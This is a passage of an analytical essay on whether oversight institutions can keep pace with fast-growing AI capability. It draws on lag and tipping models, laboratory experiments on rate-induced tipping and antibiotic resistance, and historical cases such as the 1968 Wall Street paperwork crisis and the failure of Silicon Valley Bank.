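The lag is smaller in the linear case, although it sounds worse. An institution that suits 14 per cent of present capability is 2.9 doublings behind, or about 11 months. One that is nine doublings behind suits only 0.2 per cent. The linear lag is smaller because the institution closes a share of a gap that grows exponentially, so it improves exponentially too. "Linear" adaptation in this model is therefore much faster than what most people mean when they call institutions linear.

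The unit in which tolerance stays constant matters as well:

| The institution adapts to | Constant tolerance | Long-run lag | Fastest sustainable growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The absolute gap | A fixed amount of capability | Grows without limit | None |
| The absolute gap | Half of present capability | 86% | One doubling every 2.1 years |
| The gap in doublings | Three doublings | Nine doublings | One doubling a year |

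The lags in the table are based on a doubling every four months, and all three rows use a response time of three years. In the first row, slower exponential growth only delays the failure, unless growth stops before the lag exceeds the tolerance.

A logarithmic scale would be justified if each doubling of capability created about the same amount of new work, such as one new set of tests and one revision of the rules. It could also be justified if the institution used AI itself, so that its ability to adapt grew along with capability. Psychology offers a weaker argument. Schneider and Gros (2019), in *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts*, cite the finding that the brain represents numbers, time and the strength of stimuli logarithmically. People may therefore perceive exponential growth as steady progress, but that does not mean they can write rules for it at a steady pace.

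A linear scale suits work that people must do item by item. If the number of machine-written papers doubles and each takes a reviewer three hours, reviewing time doubles too. The linear scale therefore often fits deployment better than capability.

Measures of AI progress do not settle the choice. Mehta proposes a "Capability Surge Index" that would track how fast the combined capability of the leading companies' models has been rising, the slope of their scores on standard tests, and when models cross thresholds for dangerous abilities. The index could supply r. But Mehta's measure of capability is based on computation, which can double many times, whereas a test score often cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the two could rise at very different speeds in the same year.

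### Correction that comes too late

An institution may fail because it acts on old information, even if it never needs to change its rules. Let x now be the size of a problem, such as the amount of AI-generated fraud above an acceptable level. Without correction it grows at rate a, and the institution corrects it with strength k on the basis of reports that are τ years old:

dx/dt = ax − kx(t − τ)

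If the correction strength k is smaller than the problem's growth rate a, the correction is too weak to stop the growth. If k is too large, the institution keeps tightening its rules after the problem has shrunk, then relaxes them for too long, and the swings grow. The range of k that works narrows as the delay τ gets longer. It runs from 1 to 2.5 times a when aτ is 0.5, but only from 1 to 1.17 times a when aτ is 0.9. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) proves that no value of k works when aτ is 1. For a problem that doubles every four months when unchecked, the delay must therefore be shorter than 5.8 months. An institution that forecasts present conditions instead of relying on old reports may be able to tolerate a longer delay.

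Researchers could estimate a from how fast a type of harm spreads when nobody acts against it, τ from the time between an incident and the response, and k from how much the response reduces the harm. But a is the growth rate of the problem, which may differ greatly from the growth rate of AI capability.

The failure is not rate-induced, because it depends on how large a becomes, not how fast it rises. If better AI made fraud spread faster, so that a rose gradually over decades, correction would still stop working once a exceeded 1/τ. The failure can also be reversed, since the swings die out if a falls back far enough or if the institution shortens its delay.

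*Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (Gros, 2017) applies the same idea to democracies. In the model, voters' values respond to the current state of politics, but politics responds to the values voters held some years ago. Gros set this delay at four years, roughly an election cycle. He assumed that politics takes another four years to adjust and that basic political values decay over 15 years. He varied how sensitively voters react to political change. Above a critical sensitivity, politics and values swing in a cycle instead of settling down. The cycle lasted about 25 years in one simulation. Without the delay, the system is stable at every sensitivity.

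Gros concluded that instability may begin once public opinion changes on a time scale shorter than 7 to 15 months. The limit is 7 months if the average delay is one year and 15 months if it is four years, provided that delays vary and short ones are the most common. If every delay is exactly four years, his equations give a limit of about 32 months, so the estimate depends strongly on how the delays are distributed, which nobody has measured. As support, Gros mentions swings of about the right length and size in Australian surveys of political values, but he says a proper test would need far more data.

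Schneider and Gros later looked for evidence that culture is speeding up. They found that number-one albums in the United States took about 11 weeks to reach the top in the mid-1980s and an average of 0.2 weeks in the mid-2010s. They only suggest that political opinion may have accelerated in the same way.

Vasconcelos and colleagues cite Gros when they argue that faster opinion dynamics could cause a rate-induced transition in politics. His model does not support this. Its swings depend on how sensitive voters have become, so a slower rise to the same sensitivity would end in the same swings. Gros also says that his model does not describe a change to a non-democratic regime.

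### Overload

Modelling overload requires only counts of the cases arriving, completed and waiting. Suppose an office receives 100 applications a month and can review 100. Arrivals then rise to 200 a month and stay there. By hiring, the office can raise its monthly capacity by two reviews each month. If arrivals rise steadily over 50 months or more, no backlog forms. If they double overnight, the backlog peaks at 2,500 applications after 50 months, and the office clears it after 100 months if it keeps hiring. In this case, the sudden rise causes a backlog that lasts for years but is not permanent.

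The result changes if a backlog drives staff away. Suppose that each month, for every 1,000 applications waiting, enough reviewers resign to cut capacity by one review a month. Once the backlog exceeds 2,000, the office loses staff faster than it can hire them. If arrivals double overnight, the backlog passes 2,000 while the office is still short of staff, capacity starts to shrink, and the office never recovers, even though arrivals have stopped rising. If the same increase takes longer than about 32 months, the office clears its backlog. This overload is therefore a case of rate-induced tipping. The numbers are invented, but researchers could look for this effect in personnel records.

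Overload can also lead an institution to lower its standards. If reviewers spend half as long on each application, they can handle twice as many and no backlog appears. The office then looks healthy by the usual measures while it misses faults it would once have caught. The failure will continue after the pressure eases unless reviewers return to the old standard, and some of them will never have worked to it.

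### A race between capability research and oversight research

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, model a world in which AI systems do the research. A fixed share θ of this AI labour works on oversight, and the rest improves AI capability. With A for capability and S for the capability of oversight, the equations are

dA/dt = cA^(1−β) × ((1 − θ)kA)^λ

dS/dt = c_S S^(1−β_S) × (θkA)^(λ_S)

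The constants c and c_S set the overall speed of each kind of research, and k converts capability into research labour. The exponents λ and λ_S measure how much progress increases with extra labour, while β and β_S measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The difference λ − β determines whether capability growth speeds itself up. Li and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration, a difference of 0.39. Any positive difference makes A infinite after a finite time. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must stop applying before then.

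As A approaches that point, the ratio of S to A falls to zero if λ_S − β_S is smaller than λ − β and grows without limit if it is larger. The budget share θ changes the date and the size of the gap, but not whether the ratio falls or grows. It affects the final ratio only if the two differences are equal. If both kinds of research follow the same equation, raising θ from 10 to 20 per cent roughly triples the final ratio, from 0.05 to 0.15.

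Ending the explosive growth does not guarantee that oversight keeps up. In one example from Li and colleagues, a growing share of labour moves from capability to oversight, until almost all of it has moved. Capability then grows only exponentially, but the ratio of oversight to capability (S/A) still falls towards zero, because the difficulty of finding new ideas for oversight rises too fast.

This result concerns the long run, but policy usually concerns a limited period. In the equations, halving c doubles the time before capability reaches any given level, and so doubles the oversight research that can be done by then. Li and colleagues similarly warn that their result does not show that fixed spending on safety is useless, because such spending can still affect when oversight crosses an important threshold and how much time remains to intervene. They also acknowledge assuming that the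 ratio of S to A measures whether oversight is adequate.

In the model, slower capability growth therefore improves oversight at each level of capability, but it does not prevent a collapse, because none occurs. If A stopped growing, AI labour would continue to improve S and the ratio would recover. The exponents for oversight research are unknown, and Li and colleagues argue that researchers should measure them as well as the budget. The appropriate unit for S is also unclear.

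### Collapse from dependence on AI

Like the model of skill loss by Park and colleagues, two others predict a collapse at a critical level, whatever the speed, but in these two the level is how much people rely on AI. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) models the ability of workers and organisations to deal with unfamiliar problems. People maintain this ability by diagnosing, experimenting and correcting errors themselves, and they lose it when AI does these things for them. The ability gets harder to rebuild as it declines, because mentors and established routines disappear too.

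With Battu's illustrative values, the ability settles at about 95 per cent of its maximum when people use no AI. It settles at lower levels as they use more, down to 50 per cent when AI use reaches 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1. Above 0.58, the only stable level is zero, and the ability gradually disappears. If people later stop using AI completely, the ability recovers as long as it is still above about 5 per cent of its maximum. Below that, it keeps declining unless someone actively rebuilds it, for example through apprenticeships. The failure can therefore be permanent, depending on how much people use AI and for how long. The effect reverses if people use AI in ways that make them explore more, such as asking it for competing hypotheses.

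*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also models the quality of training data. In this model, people who rely heavily on AI think less for themselves and publish more AI-generated text, which degrades later AI models. Beyond a critical level of reliance, human thinking and data quality both decline. The paper describes the model as conceptual and does not fit it to data.

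Dependence on AI could still make an institution more vulnerable to rapid AI growth. If evaluators lose the ability to work on unfamiliar problems, they will probably take longer to design tests for new systems, which means a lower α in the lag model. Since the critical rate is αw, halving α halves the fastest AI growth that the institution can keep up with. The institution could then fall behind even if AI growth does not speed up.

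## Laboratory experiments that vary only the speed of change

In a laboratory, researchers can fix the conditions at the start and end of a change and vary only how long the change takes. This is the cleanest form of the same-level comparison, and researchers can find the critical rate by repeating the trials. Physicists and biologists have run such experiments, but research on people is much further from a direct test.

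### Sound in a heated duct

In *Experimental investigation on preconditioned rate induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2017), Tony, Subarna and colleagues used a horizontal duct one metre long and 95 millimetres square in cross-section. A compressor blew air through the duct and past an electrically heated wire mesh. Sound waves in the duct make the mesh release heat unevenly, which can amplify the sound. The duct therefore has two settled states, one quiet and one with strong, regular pressure oscillations. Similar oscillations can make aircraft and rocket engines fail.

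The forcing was the heater's power. The team first changed it very slowly to find where each state exists. As the power rose, the duct stayed quiet up to a critical level, which was 828 watts in one run, and then became loud. As the power fell, the duct stayed loud until the power was 21 per cent below that level. Between these two power levels, the duct can settle into either state.

The team tested the effect of speed entirely within this range. They set the power 13.5 per cent below the critical level and used loudspeakers to create a disturbance that would die away if the power stayed constant. They then switched off the loudspeakers and immediately raised the power to 7 per cent below the critical level. In one run the rise took about 0.3 seconds, 107 times as long as sound takes to travel the length of the duct, and the power increased at roughly 170 watts per second. The oscillation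 shrank at first but then grew until the duct was loud, although the power never reached the level at which the quiet state disappears.

The power might have passed the critical level unnoticed, because the final power was only about 58 watts below that level, which varied between runs with a standard deviation of 31 watts. However, the duct stayed quiet when the team raised the power over the same range without a disturbance.

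Tony and colleagues then repeated the procedure with disturbances of different strengths and looked for the slowest rise in power that still made the duct loud. This critical rate was lower when the disturbance was stronger. They found the same pattern in a simple equation for systems of this kind:

dy/dt = μy + y³ − y⁵

Here y is the strength of the oscillation and μ is the forcing. The quiet state, y = 0, is stable when μ is below 0. As μ rises from −0.2 to −0.05, the threshold above which an oscillation grows falls from 0.53 to 0.23. An oscillation that starts at 0.4 is below the threshold at first, but would be above it if μ jumped instantly. The critical rate is about 0.0128 per unit of time. If μ rises more slowly, at 0.003 for example, the oscillation fades fast enough to stay below the falling threshold. If μ rises at 0.02, the threshold falls below the oscillation, which then grows.

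### Why "preconditioned" tipping is a weaker case

Tony and colleagues call their result "preconditioned" because it requires the initial disturbance. In the picture of the ball, the valley floor stays where it is and the hilltop moves towards it. A ball resting on the floor is safe however fast the hilltop moves, but a ball already pushed up the slope can end up on the wrong side. In pure rate-induced tipping, the floor itself moves, so even an undisturbed system can fail. If oversight were like the duct, rapid AI growth would threaten only institutions still recovering from something else, such as a scandal or the loss of senior staff.

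van der Bolt and van Nes (2021), in *Understanding the critical rate of environmental change for ecosystems*, describe a living system in which the pure form might occur. Cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, need light, but too much of it damages them. A dense population protects itself by casting shade. In a model with realistic values for a laboratory culture, light rises from 100 to 800 units. If it rises by less than about 50 units a day, the population grows quickly enough to shade itself. If it rises faster, the population collapses, although it started in its normal state and could have lived at the final light level. The critical increase takes about 14 days, so a laboratory could run the experiment, but for now the result is only a prediction.

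Speed can also change what happens when the forcing passes a critical level. In *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation* (2018), Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues gradually enriched the methane-air mixture in a small combustion chamber until oscillations began. When they enriched it faster, the oscillations started at a richer mixture and were stronger. Slower enrichment also led to oscillations, so this is not rate-induced tipping. But it suggests that after rapid growth, an institution might still seem to work at a level of AI capability that would soon break it.

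### Bacteria and rising doses of antibiotic

A duct cannot adapt, but a population of bacteria can. The best-known experiment on how speed affects adaptation is one that Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and two colleagues published in *Nature* in 2013. They grew 1,255 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* and repeatedly transferred each of them to fresh liquid. As Macmillan's *Apply What You've Learned*, a textbook exercise on the experiment, explains, every population started without any antibiotic and ended at the same concentration of the antibiotic rifampicin. The populations differed in how soon they met the full dose. Bell (2017), in *Evolutionary Rescue*, a review of the field, summarises how many survived:

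| Increase in dose | Populations | Full dose reached | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 801 | After the first transfer | Very few |
| Moderate | 270 | Halfway through | Intermediate |
| Gradual | 184 | At the very end | Most |

Part of the explanation is that more bacteria stay alive when the dose rises gradually, so a helpful mutation has more chances to appear. The team found another reason in the survivors' genes. The few populations that survived the sudden increase had a single mutation in one of the genes for RNA polymerase, an enzyme that the bacteria need to read their DNA. Those that survived the gradual increase usually had two or more mutations. The researchers then built bacteria with each mutation separately and with both together. Some of the early mutations protected the bacteria only at low doses, but they kept a population alive long enough to acquire a second mutation,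 and the combination worked at the full dose. A population that meets the full dose at once cannot evolve resistance in these two steps, as Kerr explained in the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013).

The survival rates probably exaggerate the effect of speed, because the gradual group faced the full dose only at the end, while the sudden group had to withstand it for almost the whole experiment. The genetic results do not depend on this difference, because they identify combinations that work at the full dose and that bacteria can reach only through lower doses.

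Something similar could happen in oversight if evaluators need experience with moderately capable AI systems before they can design good tests for very capable ones. A sudden jump in capability would then deprive them of that experience, and a larger budget might not make up for its absence.

### A later test with other antibiotics

Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, exposed *E. coli* to three other antibiotics and raised the dose by 100, 50 or 25 per cent every day. They grew eight separate lineages for each drug and schedule, which makes 24 lineages per schedule. All schedules reached the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing on day 4. The researchers then recorded which lineages reached the "clinical breakpoint", the dose that doctors use to classify bacteria as resistant:

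| Daily increase in dose | Planned day of reaching the breakpoint | Lineages that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 4 of 24 |
| 50% | 9 | 24 of 24 |
| 25% | About 14 | 24 of 24 |

Taking five days instead of three to raise the dose from the ordinary lethal level to the breakpoint therefore increased survival from one in six lineages to all of them. The dose kept rising, and every lineage on the 50 per cent schedule later died out too.

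The researchers also estimated the bacteria's maximum adaptation rate. Each day, they grew other lineages at a range of doses and continued with the bacteria from the highest dose that still allowed growth, so the dose rose only as fast as the bacteria adapted. Lineages on a fixed schedule began to die when their dose exceeded what at least one of these self-paced lineages could tolerate at the time, and all of them died when it exceeded what every self-paced lineage could tolerate. After 14 days, self-paced lineages tolerated about 170 times as much amikacin as unexposed bacteria, but only 15 times as much tetracycline. A species therefore has no single adaptation rate, and an oversight institution may not have one either. It might update its tests for cyberattacks faster than its rules on liability.

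Jahn and colleagues found similar main resistance mutations across schedules, and lineages that adapted slowly did not have significantly more of them. They left out the 100 per cent schedule because so few of its lineages had reached the breakpoint, but the comparison still included the self-paced lineages, which had also adapted under strong pressure. In both antibiotic experiments, faster increases killed more populations, but the stepping-stone explanation may apply only to some drugs.

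### When slower change does worse

The advantage of slow change partly depends on whether a population has to wait for new mutations. Guzella, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Slower environmental change hinders adaptation from standing genetic variation*, studied small-worm populations that already contained many genetic variants. They raised the salt concentration from 25 to 305 units, all at once in four populations and in equal steps over 35 generations in seven.

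After the sudden increase, the variant best suited to high salt spread through all four populations. During the gradual increase, a different variant spread first because it did better at low and moderate concentrations. The best high-salt variant became so rare that chance could eliminate it. The researchers then kept descendants of worms from the seven gradual populations at high salt for another 30 generations. The best variant never took over in three of the seven.

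The loss may have had other causes too. The researchers froze and thawed the worms before the second stage, which could have removed rare variants. They also kept population sizes stable and measured which variants spread, so the experiment shows poorer adaptation after slow change but no collapse. Wageningen University's *Gradual changes in the environment delay evolutionary adaptations* reports a milder result from another experiment, in which more gradual change slowed evolution but did not lead to better adaptation in the end.

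The equivalent in an institution would be a skill that some staff already have but that nobody needs yet. A regulator that adapts well to moderately capable AI might let its few specialists in more dangerous systems leave. Slower growth would then give it more time to lose them before they are needed. This argument does not apply to skills that nobody has yet.

In an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas* that Bell describes, populations that received few newcomers survived an antibiotic more often when the dose rose slowly. When the researchers added many newcomers, every population survived, however fast the dose rose. The newcomers came from a population that had never been exposed to the antibiotic, so they helped by adding numbers and genetic variety rather than resistance that selection had already produced.

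Bell considers it a robust result that populations are less likely to survive abrupt stress than gradual stress. But he warns that almost all the experiments use microbes, which have huge populations and reproduce quickly, and that field experiments are lacking. An institution is more like a small population of long-lived animals than a flask of bacteria, because it has few staff and replaces them slowly. Small populations of long-lived animals rely mainly on variation they already have, as in the worm experiment.

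### People whose workload rises

Experiments on human workload are closer to oversight, but they test a much smaller effect. Devlin, Moacdieh and colleagues had people control several tasks at once in a simulated drone command centre, with a workload that rose gradually, rose suddenly, or stayed constant at a low or high level. People whose workload changed responded faster and more accurately than those whose workload stayed constant. The researchers suggest that a changing workload may help people regulate their mental effort.

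This is the opposite of a collapse, and it does not show that a sudden rise is worse than a gradual one. Earlier studies of workload changes have found inconsistent effects, which can depend on whether the workload rises or falls, the kind of task, and whether researchers count missed signals or false alarms. Many studies compare rising with falling workloads without varying the speed of the change.

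Even a clear effect would be weak evidence about institutions. Someone in a drone simulation can become overwhelmed, but does not resign, train a successor or rewrite the rules during the session. Those slower processes are how overload could become permanent in a review office. A more relevant experiment would raise the caseloads of several teams of reviewers to the same final level over different periods, then follow the teams for months afterwards. Researchers would also have to check a sample of the teams' decisions for slipping standards.

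### What carries over to institutions

The duct and bacteria experiments show that the speed of a change can decide the outcome even when the final level is the same. They also show that researchers can measure how fast is too fast when they can repeat the trial, which they cannot do with a regulator.

Nobody knows whether oversight institutions have the alternative state that the mechanism requires, which is a more basic gap. Tony and colleagues established that their duct had two stable states before they tested the effect of speed, and in the bacteria experiment the alternative state was extinction.

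In the slow test, the duct stayed loud even when the power fell back to a level at which the duct had once been quiet. Similarly, if a regulator with the same budget and powers still failed after the activity it oversees shrank to a volume it had once handled well, that would be evidence of a second stable state.

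## Past cases in which regulated activity grew faster than its overseers

Two American cases of rapid growth in a regulated industry are unusually well documented: the surge in share trading in the late 1960s and the growth of Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023.

### The Wall Street paperwork crisis

Average daily trading on the New York Stock Exchange rose from 3 million shares in 1960 to 13 million in 1968. Brokers could arrange sales at that pace but could not complete them as quickly, because each sale required a paper certificate to pass from the seller's broker to the buyer's, and often on to a bank that recorded the new owner. The exchange wrote and enforced rules for its member firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, supervised the exchange.

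Trading volume grew steadily in the early 1960s, and the New York Stock Exchange expected this to continue. In 1965 it forecast 9 to 11 million shares a day by 1975, according to the SEC's *Study of Unsafe and Unsound Practices of Brokers and Dealers* (1971). Volume grew by a third in 1967 and reached that range eight years early.

Some of the brokers' remedies made matters worse. Firms increased their processing staff by 36 per cent in one year, as Time's *Wall Street Blue Days for Brokers* reported, but many of the new clerks had little training and made mistakes. New computers malfunctioned, and some firms had kept no manual records as a backup. According to the SEC, some firms were still tracing one day's errors when a larger number arrived. Some no longer knew which securities they held or who owned them. Theft also became easier, and the exchange's surveys recorded 1,755 cases of lost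 or stolen securities in 1968.

The exchange responded by slowing trade down. It closed one day a week for the second half of 1968 and did not return to normal hours until May 1970. It also restricted 105 firms at one time or another, for example by banning them from advertising or limiting the number of orders they could accept. These details come from the New York Stock Exchange's *Crisis in the Securities Industry* (1971), a chronology that the exchange wrote for a congressional inquiry and that puts its own conduct in a good light. The figures on late deliveries are more useful than its opinions:

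| Year | Shares traded in the year | Late deliveries outstanding at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.90 billion | $0.85 billion |
| 1968 | 2.93 billion | $4.13 billion |
| 1969 | 2.85 billion | $1.84 billion |
| 1970 | 2.94 billion | $1.39 billion |

Brokers therefore cleared most of the backlog while yearly trading stayed close to its 1968 level. Some quiet months in 1969 and early 1970 helped, but late deliveries were still only a third of their peak in the last quarter of 1970, when trading was back at 12.9 million shares a day, almost exactly the 1968 average. By the persistence test, the paperwork problem was an overload and not a lasting break.

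The crisis did permanent damage to brokers through a sudden reversal, as in return tipping. They had spent heavily on staff, computers and branch offices to handle high volume, and could not cover the cost when share prices and trading fell in 1969 and 1970. By April 1970, two-thirds of the exchange's member firms with public customers were losing money on their commission business. More than 160 brokerage firms disappeared, half of them through mergers, according to Financial History (2025).

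Oversight also suffered. The SEC had relied on brokers' annual reports, which came too rarely to expose a firm whose records had deteriorated within months. The exchange relaxed its capital rules for some troubled firms because it feared that strict enforcement would bankrupt them and hurt their customers. It also made hasty decisions. The SEC quotes the receiver of one bankrupt broker, Robinson & Co., who said the exchange had threatened to suspend the firm unless it sold part of its business. The sale removed liquid assets the firm needed to pay its customers, and the receiver considered it the most important cause of the bankruptcy. The exchange more than doubled its fund for compensating customers of failed firms in 1970, but the fund was almost exhausted by the end of that year.

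Yet both overseers recovered and became stricter. In December 1970 Congress created a corporation to protect customers' assets and gave the SEC new powers. The exchange lowered the debt a broker could carry for each dollar of capital from $20 to $15. The SEC required brokers to send it a telegram at once if their capital fell below the minimum or their records fell behind. In early 1971 the exchange restricted a struggling firm within weeks of a new surge in trading, far sooner than it had acted in the previous boom. In the lag model's terms, the crisis raised the overseers' adaptation rate.

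### Speed, preparation and technology

Brokers handled an average of 19.5 million shares a day in February 1971, so 13 million was not a critical level. Late deliveries rose only to $1.8 billion and were back below $1.5 billion by June. However, share volume overstates the increase in work, because investors were trading in larger blocks. The average trade was about 300 shares in 1968 and about 420 on a busy day in February 1971, so the number of trades each day was probably less than a tenth higher than in 1968. The SEC warned at the end of 1971 that the new system could still come under serious strain if the public returned to the market in the numbers seen in 1968.

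By August 1982, when the exchange first traded more than 100 million shares in a day, computers had taken over most of the work. Comparing 1982 with earlier years cannot separate the effect of extra time from that of better technology. The two are hard to separate even in principle, because institutions use some of that time to build and test new technology.

The role of speed is easier to judge against the exchange's own forecast. If trading had grown as forecast, brokers would not have faced 13 million shares a day until after 1975. The main remedy was a central depository, which kept certificates in a vault and transferred ownership by changing entries in a computer. The exchange had begun developing it before the crisis. The depository opened in June 1968 with the shares of four companies, covered about 1,200 issues by February 1969, and had technical problems until that August. This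 was about two years too late for the actual surge, but would have been about six years early for the forecast one. Without the crisis, the depository would have taken longer, because the exchange sped up the work in November 1967 by moving staff from another computer project, but a further delay of six years seems unlikely.

This is good evidence that slower growth would have prevented much of the backlog, but only if brokers would have used the extra time. Volume had already grown by about 60 per cent between 1960 and 1964, yet most firms had barely changed how they processed trades. The SEC Historical Society blames fixed commission rates, which protected brokers from competition and so from the pressure to automate. The exchange and the SEC both say the industry promoted its best salespeople and neglected its clerks. With the same incentives, brokers might have wasted part of the extra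 time.

Many of the firms that had invested in automation in the late 1950s and early 1960s got through the crisis without serious trouble of their own. They faced the same surge at the same speed as other firms, so speed alone did not determine which firms failed. Speed may still have mattered, because the prepared firms started with a smaller lag, and the lag model predicts that such firms can survive a faster change.

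The comparison also has to allow for the firms that failed. The brokers who handled the surge of 1971 had survived 1970, so they would probably have coped better than the average firm of 1968 even without reforms.

The SEC lost staff as its workload grew. Gadsby (1970), in *The Securities Exchange Commission*, reported that companies filed 4,706 registration statements with the agency in 1969, almost three times as many as in 1960. Its staff had fallen from 1,468 positions in 1964 to 1,303. Congress could have paid for more staff however fast the market grew, and it takes less market growth to overwhelm an agency that loses staff during a boom than one that does not. The crisis was a temporary failure. Speed contributed heavily to it, but years of neglect had also left the industry unusually fragile.

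### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invested in them. Its total assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $100 billion in 2020 and more than $200 billion in 2021, according to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). On 9 March 2023, customers asked to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day, when customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion.

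The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervised Silicon Valley Bank. Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk* explains that one group of supervisors handles banks with assets of $10 billion to $100 billion and another handles larger ones. Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the first group in 2020 and moved to the second early in 2021. The Inspector General found fault with both groups and with the handover. The first group had not changed its approach as the bank grew, and its examiners were too few and had little experience with large banks. The second was slow to assemble a team for the bank.

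The rules lengthened the delay by giving a bank that crossed into the higher category a long transition period before the stricter standards applied. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, part of its April 2023 review, the new team therefore needed considerable time to make its first assessments. Supervisors did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. The bank had stopped growing by then, but they still did not catch up in time. Its deposits had passed $200 billion in March 2022 and were down to about $166 billion a year later.

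Slower growth to the same size would have shortened this delay or made it harmless. If the bank had grown from $50 billion to $200 billion over twenty years at a constant percentage rate, it would have spent the last ten above $100 billion, under the supervisors for large banks. It actually spent about two years under them before it failed. A transition period that is reasonable for a bank growing at 7 per cent a year can last as long as an entire boom in which a bank doubles in size within a year.

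Still, slower growth probably would not have saved the bank, because the losses came from its investments. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Rates rose from 0.25 per cent in March 2022 to 4.5 per cent in December, which reduced the value of those bonds, and the bank had removed the hedges that would have protected it. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. A bank that had grown slowly to the same size, with the same bonds and customers, would have faced the same danger.

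Supervisors also knew about some of these weaknesses before the bank's fastest growth. In March 2019 examiners noted that its funding came from a narrow group of customers and could quickly become volatile. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly.

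The reason for this weak follow-through is disputed. The Federal Reserve's review puts part of the blame on policy. A 2018 law and the rules that followed it had reduced the requirements for banks of this size, and supervisors did not want to appear to be imposing large-bank standards early, against policymakers' wishes. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that the review should have blamed inflation and the central bank's own tightening of financial conditions instead of the 2018 reform. The Federal Reserve had an interest in pointing to Congress, and the think tank had an interest in defending deregulation. The review concedes that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure, though they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

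The policy explanation fits the supervisors' behaviour better than speed alone does. Growth explains why the bank was between two supervisory teams in 2021, but not why warnings had so little effect before and after that. If supervisors were reluctant to act, they would have left warnings unresolved even with more time.

Speed may have mattered more to the bank than to its overseer. If interest rates had risen by the same amount over ten years, many of the bonds would have matured, and the bank could have reinvested the money at higher rates. The bank's failure is a plausible case of rate-induced tipping, with interest rates as the forcing. The Federal Reserve's failure is not such a case because it does not pass the persistence test. The central bank still supervises large banks, and its board accepted all of the Inspector General's recommendations.

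### Drug reviews against a deadline

Neither case shows whether time pressure makes overseers' decisions worse. US drug approvals test this more directly, although they do not involve a fast-growing field. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency commits to deciding on most applications by a set deadline.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before the deadline. Drugs approved in those months were more likely than others to leave the market later for safety reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious safety warning. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion. The researchers corrected errors in their data but said the association remained. In a larger analysis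 published in 2012, Carpenter and three other political scientists again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems. They also found signs that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

This comes closer to a same-level comparison than either financial case, because the same agency reviewed all the drugs under the same law. But the drugs that reached the deadline were not a random sample. Reviewers may take longest over drugs with the most doubtful evidence, and those drugs might have caused more problems even after another six months of review. There were also few withdrawals, so reclassifying a handful of drugs can change the result.

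If the effect is real, it is evidence that overloaded reviewers lower their standards to keep up. But the pressure ends with each decision and starts again with the next application, so the study gives no information about whether lower standards would persist after the pressure was gone.

### Polanyi on the pace of enclosure

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), the economic historian Karl Polanyi used enclosure in England to argue that slowing a change can be worthwhile even if nobody can stop it. Landowners turned open fields and common land into private farms, often for sheep, and many villagers lost their homes or their living. From the late fifteenth century, Tudor and early Stuart governments passed laws against enclosure and sent commissioners to investigate it. Enclosure went ahead anyway, and later historians often treated the laws as a futile attempt to resist progress.

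Polanyi thought these historians judged the laws by the wrong standard. A government often cannot choose the direction of a change but may be able to choose its pace, which can decide whether displaced people find new work before they are ruined. In his view, the Crown slowed enclosure enough for people to find work in time, partly because the growing wool trade created jobs. He contrasted this with the Industrial Revolution, when belief in self-regulating markets discouraged governments from slowing change.

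Polanyi's argument makes the same-level comparison. He claims that it would have been a catastrophe if England had reached the same extent of enclosure faster. There is no faster enclosure of England to compare with the actual one, so the claim rests on his judgement of what would have happened.

Historians have since questioned whether the Crown slowed enclosure much at all. The local magistrates who had to enforce the laws were often landowners themselves, and under Charles I fines for enclosure became a source of royal income. J. R. Wordie estimated in 1983 that about 45 per cent of England was already enclosed by 1500, and that only 2 per cent more was enclosed in the sixteenth century and 24 per cent in the seventeenth. The low sixteenth-century figure might mean that the laws worked, but it might equally mean that landowners had little reason to enclose more land, in which case there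 was no rapid change for the Crown to slow. The Crown largely gave up resisting enclosure after 1640. Rural society changed profoundly but did not collapse under the much faster enclosure of the seventeenth century, which suggests that it could tolerate a higher speed than Polanyi feared.

His general point, that slowing a trend was not necessarily useless just because the trend eventually prevailed, still holds despite these objections because it is a point about logic. But the case is weak evidence that English society was close to a critical speed. It also concerns how a whole society adapts, a much broader question than whether an overseer can still do its job.

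### The cases that nobody investigates

Historical examples of oversight falling behind are easy to find, partly because failures produce records. US law requires an inspector general to review a bank's supervision when the bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, but a fast-growing bank that survives triggers no such review. Congress ordered the SEC's study of brokers because so many brokers had failed. In cases drawn from such reports, rapid growth and failure will nearly always appear together, even if most rapid growth does no harm.

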